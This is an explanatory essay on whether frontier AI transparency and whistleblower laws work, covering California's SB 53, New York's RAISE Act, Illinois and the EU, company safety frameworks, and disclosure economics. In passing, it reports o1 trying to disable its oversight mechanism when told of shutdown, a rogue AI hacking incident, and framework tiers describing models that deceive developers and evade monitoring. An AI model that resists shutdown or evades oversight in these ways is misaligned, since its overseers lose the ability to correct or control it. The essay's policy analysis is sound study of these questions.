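# Do transparency and whistleblower laws for AI companies work, and which details decide it?

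## The laws and what they are meant to achieve

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such laws since 2024. Most of these laws also forbid companies from punishing employees who report concerns. None of the four requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The laws rely mainly on information, and they specify who must produce it, who gets to see it, and what happens if it is false or missing.

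Transparency and whistleblower laws are meant to address an imbalance of knowledge between AI developers and everyone else. A developer runs the tests, sees the failures and uses a new model inside the company before anyone else can. Governments, customers and the public mostly learn what the developer decides to tell them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares this to energy companies not fully sharing what they knew about their products' climate effects with policymakers. Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked for the report when he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The report cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model, led to believe it would be shut down, tried to disable the mechanism overseeing it 5% of the time. OpenAI published that figure in a document released with o1 in 2024, although no law required it to.

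The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, partly records how much companies told the public before these laws. It scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed, and the average was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models once people were using them. The scores measure disclosure, so a company with poor safety measures could still score well. But they show that a legislator in 2024 who wanted to know what precautions the industry took would have found most of that information undisclosed. Bommasani and colleagues write that governments need this information when they buy AI systems, write policy, and decide where to spend a limited enforcement budget.

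### The four laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first of the American laws to take effect. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. His office promised both public trust and continued innovation in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law depends heavily on its definitions, which can be read in the full text at AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

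A *frontier developer* is a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a rough measure of a model's power. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties and all fines fall on large frontier developers. They must publish and follow a *safety framework*, which describes how the company assesses and limits severe risks. All frontier developers must publish a *model report*, which companies often call a system card, with each new model. Smaller ones need only give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

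The severe risks in question are defined narrowly. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

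Developers must report *critical safety incidents* to Cal OES, California's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from loss of control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

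SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect a *covered employee*, someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Employees with other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute. Under SB 53, a company may not punish a covered employee for a *protected disclosure*, a report whose content and recipient meet the law's conditions. Such punishment, including dismissal or demotion, is called *retaliation*. Fines under SB 53 are *civil penalties*, which a court can order without a criminal conviction, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

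Many summaries of New York's law describe a text that never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. She then signed a renegotiated version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The new version replaced the old article entirely and adopted most of California's wording. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the negotiations removed outside audits, whistleblower protections and the higher fines of the original proposal. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has ten sections, none of which deals with employees. New York did add an office within its Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules,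 and the large developers must cover its costs.

Illinois was the third state to enact such a law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first to require independent audits. The Act combines New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports with California's protection for covered employees. Auditors check whether a company has complied with the law's publication duties and its own framework, not whether the model is safe.

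The European Union's AI Act is older and broader. Its threshold for general-purpose models is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American one. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can add smaller models or exempt larger ones. A voluntary *Code of Practice* sets out in detail how developers can show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show compliance another way. Developers must report *serious incidents*, such as a single death, a major cybersecurity breach or the disruption of critical infrastructure, to the AI Office. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

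| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois law | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP, with exceptions both ways |
| What they must publish | Safety framework; model reports | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus a yearly independent audit report | Summaries, where needed to manage risk; full documents go to the AI Office |
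| What they must report | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same incidents within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same as New York | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for covered employees | None of its own | Yes, for covered employees | Yes, through the EU's general whistleblower directive |
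| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

The three American laws share long passages word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk. California's first year is therefore the best available guide to how the other two will work, which no company has yet had to obey. It is a weaker guide to how the rules will work in Europe, where the main reader of the documents is a regulator.

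### Four aims

The legislative findings at the start of SB 53 contain at least four goals, though supporters of these laws tend to speak of "transparency" as a single goal. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill behind the final RAISE Act, repeats most of them. The goals are worth separating because a law can meet one and miss another.

One aim of these laws is to gather evidence for later policy, because legislators do not know which rules AI will need in three years. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, describes this as an evidence dilemma. Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 requires several state bodies to report annually from 1 January 2027. Cal OES must summarise incidents,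 the Attorney General must summarise employees' reports, and the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

A separate aim is public accountability, which means that journalists, researchers, customers and investors can hold a company to what it has put in writing. Bommasani and colleagues favor publication because, they argue, such people are often the first to notice technological harm, given how few resources governments have. SB 53 supports this aim by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

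Early warning requires fast reporting but not publication. Incident reports serve this aim, as do the summaries that large developers send to Cal OES, normally every three months, about the risks of using their own models internally. California's legislature found that incident reports enable the government to monitor, assess and respond, while New York's version of the finding keeps only "monitor". New York also dropped California's finding that whistleblower protections are a key instrument of transparency, and the law it passed contains no such protections.

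The last aim is safer conduct by the companies themselves. The statutes pursue it least directly, although most people would expect it to be the purpose of a safety law. California's legislature declared that it intended to create more transparency, and added that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies how much care is due. They rely mainly on requiring large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks or risk a fine.

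A law can easily achieve one of these aims without the others. Incident reports to Cal OES are exempt from California's public records law, so they could give the state early warning while the public learned only an anonymised yearly total. A company could publish an honest but undemanding framework and follow it fully, which would give legislators evidence and journalists a document to quote without changing what the company does. A law could also improve a company's testing without informing the public much, because engineers who know they will have to describe their tests may improve them even if the published description is vague.

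### Trust but verify

The four aims in California are connected by the idea of "trust but verify", which Bommasani and colleagues put forward in June 2025. A month later, State Senator Scott Wiener rewrote his bill, SB 53, around it, as his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) explains. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, since they understand their models best. In return, companies must disclose what they do in a form that others can check. Bommasani and colleagues treat transparency as a means, and they caution that disclosure alone will often fall short because it usually needs a separate way of verifying what companies claim. Whistleblower protections matter because an employee can contradict a published claim from the inside.

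Support for mandated transparency extends beyond people who favour regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A rule written in 2025 to require a particular test might well have been obsolete by the time anyone enforced it.

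SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on checking them. A large developer chooses its own danger thresholds, safeguards and tests, and may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security. It must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the statute doesn't require it to hire one. CSIS notes that legislators added such a requirement while negotiating the bill, then removed it. Checking is left to Cal OES, which reviews the incident reports that companies submit; the Attorney General, who can sue; and any employees who decide to speak. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess models. Their judgment carries some weight because Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report and so has good reason to favor the design.

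### From a rule to a change in conduct

For a transparency law to make anyone safer, five things have to happen, roughly in this order.

1. The rule covers the case. SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.
2. The company, or someone inside it, produces true information. A vague framework fails here, and so does an incident that nobody at the company recognises as one.
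3. The information reaches someone able to judge it. A risk summary in the inbox of an agency without AI specialists has arrived without achieving much.
4. That person can act, for instance by suing, warning others, taking their business elsewhere or changing the law.
5. The company changes its conduct.

A calculation shows why the weakest details matter so much. If each of the five steps holds in 70% of cases, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The 70% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figures. Improving one step from 70% to 90% raises the total to about 22%. If one step falls to 10% instead, the total drops to about 2%, and it could not exceed 10% even if the other four always held. For all five to hold half the time, each would have to hold about 87% of the time.

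The steps are not fully independent. A company with a serious safety team is more likely to notice an incident, describe it truthfully and fix the cause, and an agency that can afford experts can probably afford lawyers. If the same 70% of cases passed every step, the whole chain would hold 70% of the time, but a company like that might have fixed the problem without a law. Improving one step can also weaken another. Heavier fines give officials more power to act, but they also give a company's lawyers a reason to make every published sentence harmless. A broad definition of an incident catches more cases but can overwhelm the few people qualified to read the reports. When the steps fail on different cases, the total can be lower than 17%.

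The order of these steps can also vary. A company may change its conduct while drafting a disclosure, because it expects people to read it. When a law is meant to provide evidence for later policy, legislators act on the disclosures, and companies may change nothing until a new statute passes years later.

Critics of these laws often refer to *compliance burden*, which here means cost that produces no movement along the chain. An expensive audit that exposes a false safety claim is not a burden in this sense. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York and Illinois, in three formats and to two different deadlines. The second and third reports are pure burden unless officials in New York or Illinois can see or do something that officials in California cannot.

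## Safety frameworks and model reports that companies must publish

SB 53 gets information from AI companies mainly by requiring them to publish safety frameworks and model reports. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published frameworks, which includes the laws in New York and Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### From the framework to the model report

The company must first write a framework covering the ten topics listed in Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. It must describe the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of using its models internally. The remaining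 topics are the standards it draws on, its internal governance, and the events that would lead it to update the framework.

The company must then publish the framework on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The words "comply with" make the company's own policy legally binding. The company must review the framework at least once a year, but it can strengthen or weaken it at any time without approval. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could operate under a weaker rule for almost a month before outsiders learned of it.

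A company must publish a model report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A system card that contains the required information counts as the report. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, according to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), so a company can use a model internally for months without publishing a report on it. An earlier version of the bill required companies to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use. Legislators replaced this with a requirement to send confidential summaries to Cal OES.

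Companies can use a model internally well before outside testing is finished. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and found that only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests relate to internal deployment. OpenAI said that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

The phrase "substantially modified" is also open to dispute, because each company explains in its own framework which changes are big enough to require a new report. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, reports that the mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had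 scored 31.1%. Google told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had shown the mode to be safe. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that users had probably been using an unannounced model for those seven days. Outsiders could not confirm or rule this out because the evidence was inside Google.

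### Topics without standards

The bill requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but it does not require a particular answer on any of the ten topics. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". The state holds each company to the rules that the company writes. To set its own threshold, the legislature would have had to choose a test and decide what score counts as safe. The "trust but verify" approach leaves those choices to developers.

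This design rewards vague promises. A company worried about deceptive models could promise never to release one that scores above 50% on a named test, or it could promise "appropriate" safeguards for any model that poses an "unacceptable" risk. Both promises cover the topic, but the second is harder to enforce. Anyone with the test results could show a breach of the first, while showing a breach of the second would require winning an argument over what "appropriate" means.

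xAI found out in 2025 what a precise promise can cost. Its framework of August that year ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, Gallagher reports, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model meant for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the episode cost xAI only some embarrassment. The same release today could lead to a fine, and a lawyer reviewing a framework would have good reason to strike the number out.

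Most companies already preferred loose wording in their safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to follow those frameworks, and the law gives them more reason to keep it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read the frameworks of twelve developers and found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies measured their risk relative to that of competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together without any company breaking its commitments.

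There is also a reasonable argument for loose commitments, because a strict rule that a company enforces against itself puts pressure on the company's own capability tests, which the public relies on too. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first published framework of this kind. Gallagher quotes him as saying that its strict early version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown, so everyone at the company had a reason to hope for low test results. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

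Supporters of the law reply that a modest but legally binding commitment is better than an ambitious voluntary one. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it pointed out that the leading developers already published frameworks and system cards, and that the law would require all of them to keep doing so. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) adds that companies can no longer quietly abandon such commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies.

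That reply is sound for any single promise, but it doesn't address how many promises a company will make. Suppose a developer makes ten voluntary promises and keeps six. If the law leads it to cut the list to five and keep them all, the public gets one fewer kept promise but knows which ones to rely on. Whether the public is better off depends on which promises the developer dropped, and it is worse off if they were the thresholds for stopping a release.

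Dean Ball, who advised Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on their guide to SB 53 and has since joined OpenAI, considers the law's lack of prescribed standards a strength. He argues, as the American Enterprise Institute does, that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules, and he wants technologists to lead. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticizes the law for requiring companies to state what they are doing but not to prove that it works. The school's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates the statute against ten principles and finds partial alignment on three, vague alignment on five and none on two. Some of the low marks are for subjects that SB 53 never set out to cover, such as rights in training data. The low mark for safety is a stronger criticism, because SB 53 sets no condition under which a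 company must not release a model.

A law could take a middle course between these positions by asking for more detail without dictating the content. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

### What a company may withhold

A company that does include specifics can still withhold them from the public. SB 53 permits redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Some of these redactions are easy to defend. A full account of how a model helped testers past the hard steps of making a pathogen would help someone trying to make one, and a detailed description of the controls around model weights would help someone trying to steal them.

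The company must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted text for five years. The section doesn't require the company to send that text to the state, so an investigator would have to suspect something before asking for it. Companies could most easily overuse the "trade secrets" ground, because they can plausibly regard their test methods as commercially valuable, and outsiders can't judge the results without knowing the methods.

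A company that redacts a threshold must explain the redaction to readers and keep the original text. It has neither duty if it never commits to a number in writing, so vague drafting is an easier way to reveal little. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that Meta's framework did not disclose its thresholds, and the redaction rules would not help with that kind of omission.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

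The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy for classifying models before release. For models at that level, the policy called for safeguards against misaligned behavior such as deception and sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

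OpenAI answered that the group had misread the policy. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also conceded that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and its experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, saw no ambiguity in the same documents. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

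An ambiguity defense matters under a law like SB 53 because the company that benefits from an unclear sentence also wrote it. SB 53 makes a good-faith exception to its ban on false statements, but not to the separate duty to comply with the framework. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's policy meant, and nobody has yet asked a court whether a company should benefit from its own unclear drafting.

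On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI describes it as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code of Practice. The document covers four categories of risk and defines tiers of increasing capability for three of them.

| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Help comparable to public resources, or technical help with known attack methods | Lets small groups scale up attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
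| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Loss of control | Below expert level on complex tasks; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Roughly expert level on long tasks; able to evade many methods of detection | Better than leading experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |
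| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None defined | None defined |

OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and prefers to deal with it by monitoring models after release. It also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI systems improving themselves. Other passages cover a required topic without committing the company to much. On outside assessors, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a statement that would be hard to breach. Its firmest commitment is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable by a holistic judgment.

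In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models had no sections matching the four categories. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, while the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. OpenAI (2026) had used almost the same words when it announced the document in May.

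The allegation is stronger for some categories than for others. OpenAI promised somewhat less in its framework than Forlini describes, which is a commitment to give every new model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", has none for harmful manipulation, and never expressly commits to publishing a model's tier. Manipulation is also not among the catastrophic risks that SB 53 defines.

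For cyber offense, OpenAI can argue that it published essentially the same information under a different name. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is very close to the description of Tier 3, so a reader who compared the two documents would know roughly which tier Astra had reached.

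No such translation is available for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess it. SB 53 covers models that evade their developer's control, and it requires developers to publish a summary of every catastrophic-risk assessment made under the legal framework, with the results. OpenAI wrote that it reviews the tiers in each category before it accepts the remaining risk. If it did so for Astra, it owed the public a summary; otherwise, it is hard to see how it followed its framework. OpenAI's best defense would be to show that its system cards report the relevant tests under another heading.

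Both allegations came from outsiders comparing published documents. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The Midas Project could make its February complaint only because the Preparedness Framework tied a safeguard to a named level of risk.

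### When the legal document is not the working policy

In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and other regulations. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage or loss of control by AI systems. It sorts capabilities into tiers and describes how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said it would keep its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

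Gallagher calls the compliance document significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and objects that it attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the document, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. Gallagher's organization campaigns for stricter rules, but her criticism has a clear basis in the law, since SB 53 requires a company to follow only the framework it publishes to satisfy the law.

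On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its voluntary policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. This was the best-known commitment in the industry, but it was in a document that SB 53 did not cover. Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised the law for preventing companies from abandoning commitments quietly. It did announce this change openly and list it in a changelog. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, concludes that, on balance, being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

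Keeping two documents is useful because companies would publish fewer aspirations if all of them became enforceable, and outsiders would then lose their best view of what safety staff consider necessary. OpenAI also gives the practical reason that its Preparedness Framework uses its own definition of catastrophic risk and does not depend on the law's computation threshold.

If a company's compliance framework stops describing what the company does, legislators who read it for evidence will learn about a procedure that engineers may not use. SB 53 requires a large developer to "implement" its framework as well as publish it, and a company that makes its release decisions under a different policy may not have done so. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the compliance framework and determines which ones are required. That makes sense for a regulatory filing but is odd for a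 manual on when a model is too dangerous to release.

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any document, including the voluntary policies. A company could break the law by claiming in a voluntary policy to run tests it had never run, though openly withdrawing a promise would not be a violation.

### What companies disclose, by the numbers

The most detailed study of frameworks appeared in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal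 audit.

Aviation is a harsh standard for an industry this young, and a company can score low merely because it left a good practice out of the document. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those practices was already in some competitor's framework, so it is hard to call them impractical.

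*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, covers much more than safety. It scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about training data, computing power, testing and the use of their models after release. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. SB 53 was written for several of these five companies.

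The fall in scores overstates the decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They had to gather the information themselves for six companies, and developers that prepared their own reports tended to score higher. But OpenAI's score still dropped 14 points and Meta's dropped 29, and some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. SB 53 would do little to reverse most of this, because it doesn't require companies to disclose anything about training data, energy use or economic effects. A company could therefore comply fully and still score badly.

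Model reports show a similar imbalance. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards for standard categories of information. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The leading developers do better, and the Atlas describes extensive safety testing in OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and very detailed reporting in Anthropic's for Claude 4.5. But it also finds major differences in scope, depth and structure, which SB 53 has not fixed because it prescribes no common format. More seriously, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published too little detail about their evaluations for outsiders to reproduce them.

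### Since January 2026

Of the assessments cited here, only the Future of Life Institute's includes evidence from after the law took effect, up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute reports that all five published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

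Of the eight companies graded in both editions, only Meta improved its overall grade, while xAI fell from a D to an F. These grades are weak evidence for or against the law because they also reflect matters that SB 53 does not cover, such as military contracts and harm to children, and because the institute relied mostly on public information that it could not verify.

SB 53 is not the reason frameworks or system cards exist. Twelve companies had published frameworks before it took effect, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes publishing test results in a model card or system card as common practice. The law's influence is easier to see in two newer documents, the compliance frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI both say they wrote to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's includes loss of control, a danger that its main policy reportedly leaves out. Google DeepMind's updated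 framework added internal deployment, one of SB 53's ten topics.

Even there, European rules contributed alongside California's law. OpenAI wrote one document for both jurisdictions, and its section on manipulation covers a risk outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which suggests that the European rules shaped it. Models also became much more capable during the first half of 2026, which gave developers reasons apart from the law to write more about danger. None of these studies separates the effect of SB 53 from these other influences. To do that, researchers would need to apply the same indicators before and after January 2026 to companies above and below the legal threshold. The four companies without frameworks in the institute's index make a poor comparison group, because three are Chinese and one is French, and they differ from the leading American companies in much more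 than their legal duties.

The clearest change is that a company can now be taken to court for breaking its safety promises. When xAI released a model above its own honesty threshold in 2025, critics could only point it out. But OpenAI had to maintain that it was complying with a statute when the Midas Project made its complaints in 2026, and the Attorney General could test that claim in court.

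## When published information changes what companies do

A published document can change what a company does even if nobody sues. Readers can buy from a competitor, sell their shares or write an unflattering article, and a company that expects this may improve before they do. Economists and legal scholars have studied such reactions for decades in restaurants, factories, hospitals and mines, with mixed results.

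### Why silence ought to give a company away

Economic theory raises the question of why governments would ever need to force companies to disclose anything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a seller who can prove the quality of its product at no cost will do so, because buyers assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. Economists call this "unraveling", and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes it as the best-known theory in the field.

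Suppose four firms sell a product whose quality buyers cannot see. Fully informed buyers would pay $100 for firm A's version, $40 for B's, $20 for C's and $10 for D's. If no firm discloses, buyers can only offer the average, $42.50. Firm A's product is worth more than that, so A proves its quality. Buyers now know that a silent firm must be B, C or D, so they cut their offer to the average for those three, $23.33. That is less than B's product is worth, so B discloses as well. The average for the remaining two is then $15, which gives C a reason to disclose. Only D stays silent, and buyers offer it $10.

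The National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a 1998 rule that made restaurants in Los Angeles County display hygiene grades, even though the theory implies that only the dirtiest restaurants had anything to hide. If markets worked as the theory says, a disclosure law would add costs and no information.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, and small changes to the example can change which firms disclose. If disclosure costs $8, A and B still disclose, but C stays silent because disclosing would leave it with $12, while it and D can each sell for $15 without disclosing. If buyers infer nothing from silence and keep offering $42.50 to every firm that has not disclosed, only A discloses.

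Several of the assumptions fail for AI safety. One is that sellers can prove what they say, which AI developers mostly can't. Developers vouch for their own safeguards, often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the test, whereas a restaurant's hygiene score comes from an inspector. Dranove and Jin count a seller's own statements as disclosure only if someone else can verify them, and treat the rest as marketing. Many passages in the published safety frameworks would count as marketing under that definition.

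Sellers must also know their own quality. OpenAI conceded in February 2026 that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model could work independently for long periods. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers don't know their own quality, bad sellers can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Similarly, outsiders can't distinguish a developer that withheld a test result it disliked from one that never ran the test.

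Buyers must also notice when a company doesn't disclose something and understand what that implies. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average, even when it discloses nothing. A company choosing a coding model is unlikely to notice a missing section on loss of control or know what to infer from its absence.

The most serious failure is that buyers have little reason to pay for protecting other people. In the example, A gains from disclosure because buyers will pay for quality. But SB 53 is about events that could kill more than 50 people, most of whom would probably not be the developer's customers. A business that buys a model for customer service gains little from knowing that the same model won't help a stranger make a pathogen, and may prefer a competitor's model that refuses fewer requests. If buyers pay nothing extra for this kind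 of safety, all four firms sell at the same price and none loses money by staying silent. Better tests and better-informed buyers would not solve this problem.

Some unraveling has happened anyway. Twelve developers published frameworks voluntarily, and the highest scorer among them, Anthropic, also endorsed SB 53. That fits the theory, since a firm with more to show gains more from showing it. But developers disclosed much less than the full account the theory predicts. Dranove and Jin's cigarette example may explain why. Even the makers of less harmful cigarettes did not want to disclose long-term harm, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. Similarly, an AI developer that proves its model is less likely than others to assist a terrorist also reminds customers that any model might do so.

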